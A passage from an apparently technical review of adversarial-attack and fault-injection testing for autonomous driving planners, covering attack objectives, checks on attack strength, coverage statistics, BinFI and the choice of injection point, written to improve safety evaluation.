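| GTRS-Dense | 7.90% | 5.66% | 8.01% | 7.54% | 25.82% |

At the same budget, DERAIL more than tripled GTRS-Dense's collision rate, while none of the three other attacks raised it noticeably. A tester who used only those three would have concluded that GTRS-Dense was robust.

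Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the difference in results between DP-Attacker and DERAIL entirely to the objective, but their supplement lists two other differences between the attacks. DP-Attacker starts from a random perturbation, and it runs the planner in training mode, so it attacks a somewhat different calculation from the one that chooses the trajectory. Untargeted PGD is a better comparison because, like DERAIL, it starts from a zero perturbation and runs the planner in its normal mode. Changing from untargeted PGD to DERAIL's objective raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 9.14% to 38.42%.

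They also checked whether each attack's gradient pointed toward collisions. For two logs, they built a separate loss that represents collisions and compared its gradient with those of DERAIL and DP-Attacker using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two gradients point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on the two logs, and DP-Attacker averaged −0.02 and −0.07. This check takes little computing time, so a tester can use it to reject an unsuitable objective before running a full campaign.

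Bouzidi and colleagues found more collisions when they removed the braking term from DERAIL's objective. GTRS-Dense's collision rate rose from 48.73% to 56.96% in the 79-scene test, and the rates for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-DP also rose. The braking term rewards slow progress, which works against the term that rewards driving far forward. Removing the sideways term cut DiffusionDrive's road departures from 40.51% to 3.80%. A tester who wants the worst case for several kinds of harm should therefore run a separate search for each.

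### What a random patch achieves

Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated an adversarial patch on the back of a nearby vehicle. They optimised one patch for each log and compared it with a patch of random colours:

| Planner | Success, random patch | Success, DERAIL patch | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 44.78% | 68.66% | 1.30% | 2.15% | 13.56% |
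| GTRS-DP | 55.22% | 61.19% | 9.34% | 9.24% | 10.68% |
| GTRS-Aug | 47.76% | 50.75% | 2.59% | 2.60% | 9.12% |
| GTRS-Dense | 41.79% | 52.24% | 0.69% | 0.73% | 2.90% |

The random patch barely changed the number of collisions, but it had a success rate of 42% to 55% because any drop in the driving score counted as a success. A harmless change to the image raises the score slightly in some cases and lowers it slightly in others, so a useless attack should have a success rate near 50%.

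All the success rates in the table are multiples of 1/67, so the study also seems to count success once per log. In a separate test on a single log, the rates were all 0% or 100%, although that log apparently contained 12 scenes. The random patch's success rate against GTRS-Aug in that test was 100%, even though it lowered GTRS-Aug's driving score by only 0.01%.

The success rate can also hide a real effect. For GTRS-Aug, the optimised patch succeeded in 34 logs and the random patch in 32, yet the collision rate rose from 2.60% to 9.12%. The 100% success rates that Bouzidi and colleagues report for the digital attack are therefore of little use without the collision rates.

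Requiring a minimum effect avoids this problem, but then the result depends on the minimum. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2024) attacks older driving networks and counts an image as a success when the steering output changes by more than a chosen angle. With a threshold of 3.5°, it reports success on 96.3% of images. The average steering error was 29.2° for one network but only 3.54° for another, so a slightly higher threshold could have changed the second network's result considerably. The tests used recorded images, and no car followed the altered steering commands.

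### Checking that the search was strong enough

Most methods for checking an attack come from research on image classifiers, where developers often announced defences that later attacks broke. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks on thirteen published defences, each based on a study of the defence's paper and source code. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) note that the original evaluations of all thirteen defences had overestimated robustness, although guidelines for such evaluations already existed. They propose six automatic checks for common failures of gradient-based attacks.

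Two of the checks come before the attack, on a small sample of inputs. The gradient must exist and must not be zero, and the loss must not jump around when the input barely changes. For the second condition, Pintor and colleagues draw 100 tiny random changes and flag a problem if the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average. Driving planners can easily fail the first condition. Selecting the highest-scoring trajectory gives a zero gradient almost everywhere, because a small change to the image usually leaves the same candidate on top. During the search, DERAIL replaces the selection with an average of all candidates, weighted by their scores:

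τ̂ = Σ softmax(βℓᵥ) · τᵥ.

Here τᵥ is a candidate trajectory, ℓᵥ is its score, and β controls how strongly the average favours the highest scores. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, returned the last perturbation even if it failed and an earlier one had worked. AutoAttack, a package that combines several attacks, returns the original image if it finds no successful perturbation. If a tester then passes that image to another model, that model is tested without any attack. A tester can avoid both problems by recording the result of every perturbation and keeping the most damaging one.

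**More iterations must stop helping.** Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far and calculate how much it improved over the last k iterations, as a share of its whole range:

D = |L̂ₙ − L̂ₙ₋ₖ| / (max L̂ − min L̂).

With k = 10, they treat the search as unfinished if D is 1% or more. A driving test should apply the same idea to the collision count, since the loss can level off while the count is still changing. The simplest way is to keep doubling the number of iterations until the count stops rising. Tests of restarts and step sizes work the same way.

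**Larger budgets must not weaken the attack.** A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and plotting results against budget shows whether the attack meets this requirement. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) lists such a curve in its appendix as an item on Carlini and colleagues' checklist. If the attack weakens as the budget grows, the tester can start the search at the larger budget from the best perturbation found at the smaller one. As long as the search keeps its best result, the attack will then do at least as well on the objective at the larger budget.

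A classifier attack with no limit on the perturbation size ε must succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole image, for instance with a picture from another class. If the attack still fails, its search is faulty. In a driving test, even a perfect attack may not cause a collision in every scene, because some scenes have nobody to hit. For planners that choose from a fixed list of trajectories, such as GTRS-Aug, a tester can find the largest number of scenes in which an attack could cause a collision by counting those where at least one candidate trajectory would collide.

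**An optimised attack should do more damage than noise of the same size.** *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The driver-assistance system OpenPilot uses a network to estimate the distance to the car ahead. At distances of up to 20 metres, Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.45 metres in that estimate, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise. But noise did more damage to a stop-sign detector, whose average precision was 70.49% under noise and 95.09% under Auto-PGD.

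Chen and colleagues say that Auto-PGD has limited effect in this detection task. But unless the noise was much larger than the attack's changes, a tester who gets a result like this should look for a mistake in the attack, such as an objective that doesn't fit the detector. The result is not good evidence that the detector resists optimised attacks.

**The attack must take defences into account.** Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because those settings suit the systems they were developed on. An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search. Pintor and colleagues give the example of a defence that compresses images before classification. Its developers evaluated it with an attack that ignored the compression.

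DERAIL's tests of defences have this weakness. Bouzidi and colleagues applied colour changes, smoothing or noise to images they had already attacked. Smoothing reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 44.29% to 27.15%, but an attacker who knew about the smoothing could have optimised the attack to work despite it, so the improvement may not hold against such an attacker. The negative results are more reliable, because smoothing that did not help GTRS-DP against an attacker who ignored it would hardly do better against one who accounted for it.

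The search can also leave out parts of the planner. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense combine an imitation score, which measures how closely a trajectory resembles human driving, with predictions of collisions and other hazards. According to the supplement to *Off the Rails*, the weighted average for GTRS planners uses the imitation scores. If the code does the same, the search left out the predictions meant to rule out dangerous trajectories. For GTRS-DP, Bouzidi and colleagues reduced the number of trajectory proposals from 100 to 4 during the search to save memory. In both cases, an attack that works on the simplified planner may fail on the full one. Pintor and colleagues check for this by counting the perturbations that succeed on the simplified model but not on the real one.

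An attack that passes every check can still miss weaknesses in the system. Pintor and colleagues compare their method for checking attacks to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't prove that there are none.

### When response curves cross

A response curve shows the rate of a safety outcome at different values of one setting. Suppose a tester runs two planners through the same 100 scenes and counts collisions at four budgets:

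| Budget ε | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 2/255 | 6 | 10 |
| 4/255 | 18 | 14 |
| 8/255 | 45 | 24 |

Planner A drives better with no attack and at 2/255, but planner B has fewer collisions at 4/255 and 8/255. If collisions change linearly between the measured points, both planners have 12 collisions at 3/255. Testing only at 2/255 would therefore give the opposite safety ranking from testing only at 8/255.

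In DERAIL, DiffusionDrive had a lower collision rate than GTRS-Dense with no attack (0.99% versus 7.90%), but a higher one at ε = 8/255 (38.42% versus 25.82%).

Both attacked collision rates are lower bounds on the rates under the worst attack at 8/255. GTRS-Dense's could be further below its true rate, especially if the search did not use its collision predictions, so the results do not establish that GTRS-Dense is safer against that attack. In the 79-scene test, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 14.6 percentage points higher than GTRS-Dense's with the full objective and 7.0 points higher without the braking term. About half of the gap therefore depended on how the tester searched, with no change to the attacker's budget.

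If the curves still cross after a thorough search, the ranking depends on ε, and the tester has to justify the chosen value. Small budgets come from image classification, where researchers want a change that leaves the correct label the same. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such limits don't match real-world threats perfectly, but defend them as well-defined. In the digital attack that Bouzidi and colleagues assume, the attacker already controls the camera feed and has no obvious reason to stop at 8/255, since the driver doesn't normally look at the images the planner receives. A small ε could still matter if the car checks its images for tampering. The tester could then set the budget at the largest change the check would miss. Without such a reason, the tester should report both curves and the budget at which they cross, rather than name one planner as safer.

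## Choosing a fault model and estimating a failure rate from it

An attack search looks for the most damaging input within a budget, but for random faults the useful figure is usually an average, the share of all possible faults that the system would survive. Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers have estimated such averages by fault injection for decades. They found that the estimate can change a great deal with the faults they inject, and sometimes with the way they count the results.

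### The four parts of a campaign

Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed testing fault-tolerance mechanisms by injecting physical faults into a prototype. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe a campaign by four sets, abbreviated FARM:

- F contains the faults to inject.
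- A contains the activity of the system during the test, which decides whether a fault takes effect.
- R contains the readouts, or what the tester records in each experiment.
- M contains the measures that the tester calculates from the other three.

They applied the scheme to Delta-4, a European design for a network of computers that keeps working when one of them fails. Each fault forced up to three pins on the chips of one computer's network controller to zero or one. The activity was two types of message traffic between four computers. The readouts recorded whether the faulty computer detected the error and left the network, and whether the other three kept communicating correctly. The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks of machine time.

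In a driving test, A is the scenario. A fault that hides pedestrians has no effect on an empty road, so a collision rate means little unless the reader knows the routes, traffic and weather used in the test.

The readouts also depend on when the tester ends the experiment. Arlat and colleagues point out that an error the system would have detected later counts as undetected, which makes the detection mechanism look worse than it is. In a driving test, stopping early often makes the system look safer than it is. If the run ends while a corrupted value is still in memory, the tester records a safe drive, although the car might have crashed a minute later.

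### Coverage depends on the fault distribution

For a list of possible faults, coverage is a weighted sum:

c = Σ p(f) · c(f).

Here p(f) is the probability that the fault is f, and c(f) is the probability that the system handles f safely, averaged over the expected activity. An injection campaign measures c(f), but the weights p(f) have to come from another source, such as field data on memory errors.

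The CARLA campaign by Piazzesi and colleagues shows how much the weights matter. With injected values of up to ±1,000, the car avoided a collision in 4 of 20 runs when the fault was in one neuron, and in 17 of 20 when it was in one weight. Taking these results at face value, c(f) is 0.20 for neurons and 0.85 for weights. If 10% of real faults affected neurons and 90% affected weights, coverage would be

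0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.785.

If the shares were the other way round, it would be

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.265.

The car and its 40 drives are the same in both calculations.

A tester can also set the weights without noticing, by choosing a range of values. In *SUFI*, Maleki and Sangchoolie (2021) injected faults into models of driver-assistance functions in SUMO, a traffic simulator. One target was a parameter for how eagerly a car changes lanes. At higher values, the car accepts smaller gaps. The normal value is 1, and they drew 100 replacement values evenly from the range 1 to 1,000. Suppose the lane change becomes dangerous at any value above 50. Even draws would then produce a dangerous value about 95% of the time. Draws spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000, would do so only 43% of the time. Neither figure describes real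 sensor faults unless someone has measured the values those faults produce.

Maleki and Sangchoolie wanted to find weaknesses, and their range is reasonable for that purpose. They stopped at 1,000 because larger values led to the same class of outcome. They injected faults only during a ten-second window in which the car was likely to change lanes. Both choices help expose problems, but they also mean that the share of harmful injections does not estimate how often the car would fail on the road.

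A tester can inject equal numbers of each fault type instead of matching their natural proportions, publish the results by type and apply the weights afterwards. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) presents statistical methods for this approach, in which the tester divides the possible faults and activities into groups and samples each group. If new field data change the weights, the coverage can be recalculated from the results by type without repeating the drives, but not from the combined percentage alone.

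### How many injections a campaign needs

Most campaigns can test only a sample of the possible faults. If the tester draws n faults independently and a share p of them leads to failure, the usual 95% margin of error is

e = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for n gives the number of injections needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/e².

Before the campaign p is unknown, so a cautious tester uses p = 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of one percentage point,

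n = 3.8416 × 0.25/0.0001 = 9,604.

A margin of five points needs only 385 injections. With 20 runs, as in each of the CARLA fault conditions, the worst-case margin is about 22 points. If the full list of faults is short, the tester needs fewer injections for the same margin. For a list of 10,000 faults, drawing about 4,900 without repetition gives a margin of one point.

A margin of one percentage point can still be too coarse. If one fault in 1,000 causes a crash, an estimate of 0.1% ± 1 percentage point is of little use. Estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 injections.

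When a campaign produces no failures at all, the formula breaks down, because putting p = 0 into it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead ask how high the failure probability could be if a run of n successes still had a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 injections without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes 3,000 injections without a failure.

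The Delta-4 results illustrate both cases. With the improved hardware, the system failed to tolerate 18 of 4,019 activated faults, which gives a coverage of 99.55%, with 95% limits of 99.34% and 99.70%. The faulty computer never disconnected exactly two healthy ones from the network. For this kind of failure, Arlat and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.07%, which matches 3/4,019.

Coverage has to be combined with the rate at which faults occur before it says anything about the rate of failures. As long as faults are rare, the failure rate is approximately

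λ(1 − c),

where λ is the fault rate. If a Delta-4 computer had one activated fault every 1,000 hours, a coverage of 99.55% would mean 4.5 failures per million hours.

The formula depends on 1 − c, so when coverage is high, a small uncertainty in it causes a large uncertainty in the failure rate. Arlat and colleagues put their coverage figures into a model of the whole network. Under the more optimistic of two assumptions, the average time to the first failure was up to 2,000 times as long for the network as for a single computer. The limits on coverage were less than half a percentage point apart, but within them the factor could be anywhere from 800 to 4,000.

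All these calculations assume that the tester drew the faults and scenarios independently from the distribution of interest. Injecting 9,604 faults on one route gives a precise estimate of coverage on that route but little information about coverage on others.

### Faults that never take effect

Some injected faults are never activated, because the system may overwrite the wrong value before using it or never use it. Counting these experiments as successes makes the system look better at handling errors than it is.

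Suppose a tester runs a driving system 1,000 times and injects one fault per run by changing a stored value. The system uses the changed value in only 100 of the runs, so only 100 faults are activated, and the car crashes in 40 of those runs. The car survives 96% of the injected faults but only 60% of the activated ones. A busier route might activate 500 of the faults. If the car again crashed in 40% of those runs, it would survive only 80% of the injected faults, although it handled activated faults as well as before.

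When Arlat and colleagues measure how well the mechanisms handle errors, they class experiments in which the fault was not activated as non-significant. They identified these experiments with a current sensor on each injection device and found that 93% of the faults had been activated, which they attribute to the mix of faults and the variety of message traffic. They also separately counted undetected errors that seemed harmless. Some of these errors might still have been hidden in the system, so a cautious estimate treats them as failures.

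It can be hard to decide what counts as fault activation in software. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) gives the example of a program that reads a corrupted value and then discards it. One tool would record an activated fault and another would not. The paper concludes that comparisons between programs should not depend on this distinction.

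Both positions are reasonable, because they answer different questions. The share of activated faults that cause a crash measures how well the car copes with errors. The share of all injected faults that cause a crash also includes the chance that the error never arises, which is a real advantage against random faults. A tester who records activation can report both:

P(crash | injected) = P(activated | injected) × P(crash | activated).

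In the example, 0.04 = 0.10 × 0.40. A different definition of activation changes the two factors on the right but not their product. The definition matters more when there are no crashes. If 300 injected faults cause no crashes and only 30 of them were activated, the upper bound on the crash rate is about 1% per injected fault but about 10% per activated fault.

### When a higher percentage means more failures

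Schirmeier and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should use coverage to compare two programs. Their fault model is a single random bit flip in memory, equally likely in every bit and at every moment of the run. The number of possible faults, which they call the fault space, is therefore the running time in processor cycles multiplied by the number of memory bits in use.

Their first example is a tiny program that prints "Hi". It runs for 8 cycles and uses 16 bits, so there are 128 possible faults, of which 48 spoil the output. Its coverage is 1 − 48/128 = 62.5%. They then add four instructions at the start that do nothing. The program now runs for 12 cycles and has 192 possible faults, but the same 48 spoil the output. Coverage rises to 75%, although the program is no safer.

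The same thing happened with real protective software. Schirmeier and colleagues had added checksums and duplicate copies of important data to two test programs for an operating system:

| Program | Coverage before | Coverage after | Harmful faults before | Harmful faults after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIN_SEM2 | 87.97% | 99.99% | 5.08 × 10¹¹ | 3.15 × 10⁸ |
| SYNC2 | 87.07% | 98.76% | 8.55 × 10⁷ | 5.02 × 10⁸ |

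Coverage improved in both programs. The number of harmful faults fell by a factor of about 1,600 in BIN_SEM2 but rose almost sixfold in SYNC2. The protected version of SYNC2 ran 32 times as long and used nearly twice as much memory, so there were 61 times as many opportunities for random bit flips, which outweighed the lower risk per fault.

Their solution is to compare the estimated number of harmful faults in the whole fault space:

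F = w · (failures in the sample/size of the sample),

where w is the size of the fault space. Because bit flips are so rare that two in one run are practically impossible, the probability that a run fails is proportional to F.

A driving system that crashes in a smaller share of fault-injection runs can still be more likely to crash on a given trip if it is exposed to more faults. Suppose planner A completes a route in 100 seconds and crashes in 10% of runs with one injected bit flip, while the more hesitant planner B takes 200 seconds and crashes in 6%. If they use the same amount of memory, B is exposed to twice as many bit flips per trip. The relative risk is 100 × 0.10 = 10 for A and 200 × 0.06 = 12 for B, so B is more likely to crash on a given trip. A larger neural network is also exposed to more bit flips, because it occupies more memory.

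Shortcuts in choosing faults can also distort the percentage. A bit flip has the same effect at any moment between a program writing a value and next reading it, so testers often run one experiment for the whole interval. Schirmeier and colleagues show that testers must then weight each result by the length of its interval. Without these weights, the coverage of the original SYNC2 would have been 53.83% instead of 87.07%. Testers of driving systems make a similar mistake if they inject one fault per traffic situation and give two seconds at a crossing the same weight as a minute on an empty road.

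### Resemblance to real faults

Correct weights do not help if the injected faults are nothing like those that occur in use. Arlat and Crouzet (2003) call this issue fault representativeness, the plausibility of the fault model compared with actual faults. They suggest judging it by the errors a fault produces rather than by its physical cause. An earlier study by Christmansson (1998) supports this approach. It found that the type of error affected the symptoms of failure more than the type of fault did.

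Programming mistakes are particularly hard to imitate. Testers often simulate a faulty software component by making it return an error code or corrupting the data it passes on, for instance with bit flips or random values. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that such injections have exposed fragile systems, but say it is unclear whether the injected errors represent real bugs. In another version of the work, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues cite failure data from systems in operation showing that bugs also lead to wrong data and invalid states. A test that simulates only crashed components would miss these errors.

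For a driving system, the pattern of errors over time can matter as much as their number. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 10% of frames. If the tester drops frames independently at that rate, the chance that the next ten are all missing is one in ten billion, and the tracker will almost always bridge the gaps. If the real misses come from low sun, they may last for a second or more at a time. A test with these longer gaps could have the same average miss rate, but it would be much harder for the car to pass. The tester can check whether the injected gaps are realistic by comparing their lengths with those in recordings from real drives.

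### Different fault models find different weaknesses

A distribution of real faults is often unavailable. Winter, Sârbu and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Fault Models on Software Robustness Evaluations*, also name two drawbacks of using one. First, the results apply only to the conditions the distribution reflects, so every new use of the software needs a new evaluation. Second, a distribution of typical faults gives almost no weight to a rare fault with disastrous consequences. They prefer the fault models that reveal the most weaknesses for the least effort.

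Winter and colleagues define a fault model by where to inject, what to inject, when to start and how long the fault lasts. A single existing tool, Xception, allowed more than 90 combinations of these settings. Their study compared four models on the drivers of an embedded version of Windows: bit flips in the values passed between components, bit flips in the program code, substitutions that depend on the type of data, and random values.

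One of their measures is the share of the tested operating-system services in which a fault model causes at least one failure. They call this share coverage too, but it describes the test, and a high value means the test found many weak points. A second measure counts the services that only one of the models exposed. A third is the number of failures per injection. A model can score high on the third measure by triggering the same weakness repeatedly and still miss a service that a lower-scoring model would expose.

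Replacing one fault model with another that is faster to run is therefore risky. Winter and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which corrupting the data passed between components was not a valid substitute for mistakes in the components' code. Johansson, Suri and Murphy found in *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation* that bit flips took more time than random values or substitutions by data type, so testers may be tempted to leave them out.

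Winter and colleagues compare fault models, but the choice also affects a comparison between products. In this invented example, two cars face two kinds of camera fault:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Handles brief image noise safely | 99% | 95% |
| Handles a frozen image safely | 60% | 90% |
| Coverage if 5% of faults are frozen images | 97.05% | 94.75% |
| Coverage if 40% of faults are frozen images | 83.4% | 93.0% |

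Car A has higher coverage than car B when frozen images make up less than about 12% of faults, and lower coverage when they make up more. A test that injects only noise would favour car A without showing that the ranking could change.

### Searching for critical bits with BinFI

Random injection is efficient for estimating an average but poor at finding every dangerous fault. In *BinFI*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) looked for the critical bits in neural networks, which are those that would make the output unacceptably wrong if flipped. They flipped one bit at a time in a network's intermediate results while it processed an image, leaving the image and the stored weights unchanged.

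BinFI relies on the assumption that a larger deviation at the point of the fault causes a deviation at least as large in the output:

|E(x)| ≥ |E(y)| when x > y > 0 or x < y < 0.

Here x and y are the changes that two bit flips make to the same number, and E is the resulting change in the output. Chen and colleagues require both x and y to be well away from zero. The assumption is plausible because many operations in a neural network preserve order, including multiplying by a fixed weight (apart from a possible change of sign) and taking the maximum of several values.

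In the BinFI paper's number format, flipping the lowest bit changes a value by about 0.001, and flipping the highest bit below the sign changes it by more than a million. If the assumption holds, a boundary separates the critical higher bits from the harmless lower ones. BinFI finds this boundary by binary search. It flips a bit in the middle of the range, and if the output becomes unacceptable, it treats all higher bits as critical and continues among the lower ones. If the output stays acceptable, it continues among the higher ones. BinFI searches the zeros and the ones separately because changing a 0 to a 1 increases the number, while changing a 1 to a 0 reduces it.

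For 32-bit numbers, BinFI needed about a fifth as many injections as flipping every bit. It found on average 99.56% of the critical bits identified by that exhaustive test, and 99.63% of the bits it marked as critical were critical. Random injection with the same number of trials found about 19% of the critical bits. With as many trials as there were bits, it still found only about 63%, close to the expected share of 1 − 1/e (63.2%), because random draws often repeat bits.

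For the average failure rate, however, Chen and colleagues recommend random injection, which came almost as close to the true value with far fewer trials.

The assumption fails when two effects of the same fault partly cancel out. Chen and colleagues give the example

E(x) = 2 · max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0).

A deviation of 2 changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0, but a deviation of 0.5 changes it by −0.5. If BinFI tried the larger one first, it would wrongly mark the smaller one as harmless. In a version of the image classifier AlexNet that rescales each value relative to its neighbours, only 76.4% of the bits that BinFI marked as critical were critical. Chen and colleagues also doubt that the method would suit ordinary programs, where a larger error can make the program take a different branch.

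A complete driving system contains many such branches. For example, a plausibility check may reject a speed reading of 900 km/h but accept one that is 15 km/h too low, in which case the smaller error is the dangerous one. BinFI's tests did not include such checks. Two of its eight models were steering networks, from Nvidia and Comma.ai, that turned recorded images into a steering angle, but the tests did not use that angle to drive a simulated car.

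The number of critical bits also depended on how large a steering error counted as unacceptable. Chen and colleagues found that 52.9% of the tested bits in the Nvidia network were critical when they allowed the steering angle to be wrong by up to 5°, and 40.9% when they allowed up to 60°.

### Applying these methods to attacks

Several of these methods work equally well for attacks. Testers also need to describe the attack, the scenario, the readouts and the measures, and to check that the disturbance took effect. The Spatial Transformation attack in the CARLA campaign, which probably left most images unchanged, is equivalent to a fault that is never activated. Percentages can mislead in the same way. If a tester starts an attack at random moments, adding a long stretch of empty road to the route lowers the share of attacks that cause a crash, but an attacker can wait until the car reaches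 the crossing.

A tester can use binary search, as BinFI does, to find the smallest perturbation budget ε that causes a collision in a scene. This works because the worst case can't become milder as ε grows, but the attack has to be strong enough at every value tried. Binary search isn't guaranteed to work for the timing of an attack, because a disturbance that causes a crash at one moment can be harmless both earlier and later.

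Sample-size formulas apply only to what the tester draws at random, which in an attack test is usually the scenes. If a fixed attack causes no collisions in 300 randomly chosen scenes, it would probably cause one in fewer than 1% of scenes of that kind. That bound does not cover a stronger attack. Drawing the perturbations at random does not help either, because an attacker will search for a dangerous one. If 300 random perturbations of one image are all harmless, then at most about 1% of such perturbations are likely to be dangerous, but the attacker needs only one.

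Coverage and failure rates do not carry over, because they need the weights p(f). Maleki and Sangchoolie use random bit flips to represent both hardware faults and attacks such as jamming. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the share of bit flips that cause trouble is not the probability that an attack succeeds. Past attacks cannot supply the weights either, since attackers change their methods when a defence appears. For an attacker who can choose freely from a set of faults, the weighted average gives way to the worst case:

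c = min c(f), taken over all the faults f that the attacker can cause.

In the example of the two cars, an attacker who can either add noise or freeze the image would freeze it. Car A would then be safe in 60% of cases and car B in 90%, however rare frozen images are in normal use. These figures are averages over the moments when the image might freeze, so an attacker who can also choose the moment could lower both.

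## Deciding where to inject and following the error to a collision

Testers can change the camera image, the values inside the network, or the objects and distances that perception passes to the planner. Making the change later in this chain usually takes fewer resources, but testers have to assume more about the stages they skipped.

### What each injection point includes and skips

| Injection point | What the test includes | What it skips | Main cost |
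|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | The whole network and everything after it | How the disturbance gets into the image, unless the simulator models that too | Realistic images, a run of the network for every frame, and often a search |
| Inside the network | The later layers and everything after them | Whether a real fault or input would produce that value | Access to the network's code, and a huge number of possible locations |
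| Perception output | Planning, control and the vehicle | Whether perception would make that error at all | Data on how large real errors are and how long they last |

Injecting into the image comes closest to a real attack, because the network itself produces the errors, but many runs may produce no perception error. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* that only some patches fool the network, and only some of those mistakes lead to unsafe driving. They therefore wrote wrong values directly into the network's output, using error sizes from earlier studies of patches.

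Each of their runs thus assumed an attack that had already worked. If a patch can cause a collision only through that perception error,

P(collision | patch) = P(error | patch) × P(collision | error),

and injection at the output measures only the second factor. Suppose a patch fools the network in 30% of approaches, and 80% of those errors end in a collision. The patch then causes a collision in 24% of approaches, but a test that injects at the output would report 80%.

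Injecting errors between perception and control can save a lot of computing. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected false perceptions, which they call hallucinations, at this point. The simulator supplied the positions of the other cars, so no image network had to run, and they completed 18,356 valid runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

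Output injection requires the tester to decide what the errors look like. Nascimento and colleagues note that some earlier error models start from the objects in the simulator. These models can move or delete a car but may be unable to add one that isn't there. Output injection can also miss attacks such as DERAIL, which changes the scores of candidate trajectories and need not alter any object list.

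### A distance error and the braking threshold

Suppose a car at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) closes on one at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), so the gap shrinks by 8.9 metres every second. The car can brake at up to 3.5 m/s², the limit that Chen and colleagues took from OpenPilot's safety checks. While it slows to the speed of the car ahead, the gap shrinks by

(difference in speed)²/(2 × braking) = 8.94²/(2 × 3.5) = 11.4 metres.

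The car starts braking at this limit when it measures a gap of 30 metres. If it overestimates the gap by e metres, it starts when the true gap is 30 − e metres. It then collides if 30 − e is less than 11.4, that is, if e is greater than 18.6.

| Strongest braking | Gap needed | Smallest overestimate that causes a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (slippery road) | 20.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | 11.4 m | 18.6 m |
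| 8 m/s² (hard emergency braking) | 5.0 m | 25.0 m |

Errors of 18 and 19 metres would score almost the same on a measure of distance accuracy, but when the car brakes at 3.5 m/s², only the 19-metre error causes a collision. That collision is mild, at about 1.7 m/s, whereas an error of 25 metres makes the car hit the one ahead at 6.7 m/s. Each counts as one crash in a collision count, so it helps to record the impact speed as well.

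The error's pattern over time can matter more than its typical size. Chen and colleagues added 10 metres to the measured distance when the true gap was below 80 metres, 15 metres when it was below 25, and 38 metres when it was below 20. A constant error of 10 or 15 metres would be harmless in their example. With the stepped error, the measured gap falls to 35 metres, jumps to 40, falls to 35 again and then jumps to 58. The car never starts braking because the measured gap never reaches the 30-metre braking threshold.

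OpenPilot does not brake at one fixed distance, so these thresholds do not apply to it directly. But the Auto-PGD attack on OpenPilot showed that large errors at short range are plausible.

### Tracking, sensor fusion and planning

A tracker can keep an object on its list when detection briefly fails, which can also prolong a false detection. Suppose the tracker accepts a new object after three detections in a row and drops it after ten misses. At 20 frames per second, a 0.15-second disturbance could then keep a non-existent car on the list for another half-second, long enough for the autonomous car to start braking.

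Sensor fusion helps against an attack on one sensor only if clean data from another can override the corrupted data. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, Sahu and colleagues attacked only the cameras of Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving agents that also use lidar. Blurring every frame still cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74.24 to 1.47. A learned fusion network mixes camera and lidar features before it produces a path, so correct lidar data does not automatically override corrupted camera data.

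Transfuser scored 0.26 when severe electromagnetic interference affected every frame, almost as low as with blurred images. But with blurred images, the agent drove about 730 metres and collected penalties equivalent to about twelve collisions with other vehicles, whereas under interference it got stuck after about three metres with no recorded infraction.

Interfuser has a safety controller that constrains its commands. Sahu and colleagues credit this controller with the agent's smaller losses under attack. The controller also made the car drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, so the golden run timed out with only 74.24% of the route complete. In three of the nine interference settings, the attacked car scored 100. The golden run scored lower because of the time limit, so the difference is not evidence that interference made Interfuser safer.

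On the single 1,130-metre route used in these tests, weaker attacks sometimes did more damage. Transfuser scored 100 when severe interference affected every fourth frame, but only 21.6 when it affected every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the coloured strips cover something important. Chance differences between runs could also produce this pattern, and only repeated runs of each setting could distinguish these explanations.

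Planning can turn a larger error into fewer collisions. In 2023, Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, in *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, bypassed perception and gave a rule-based planner a false position for its own car while it overtook another:

| Sideways error | Collisions | Emergency braking in the passing lane | Overtaking completed |
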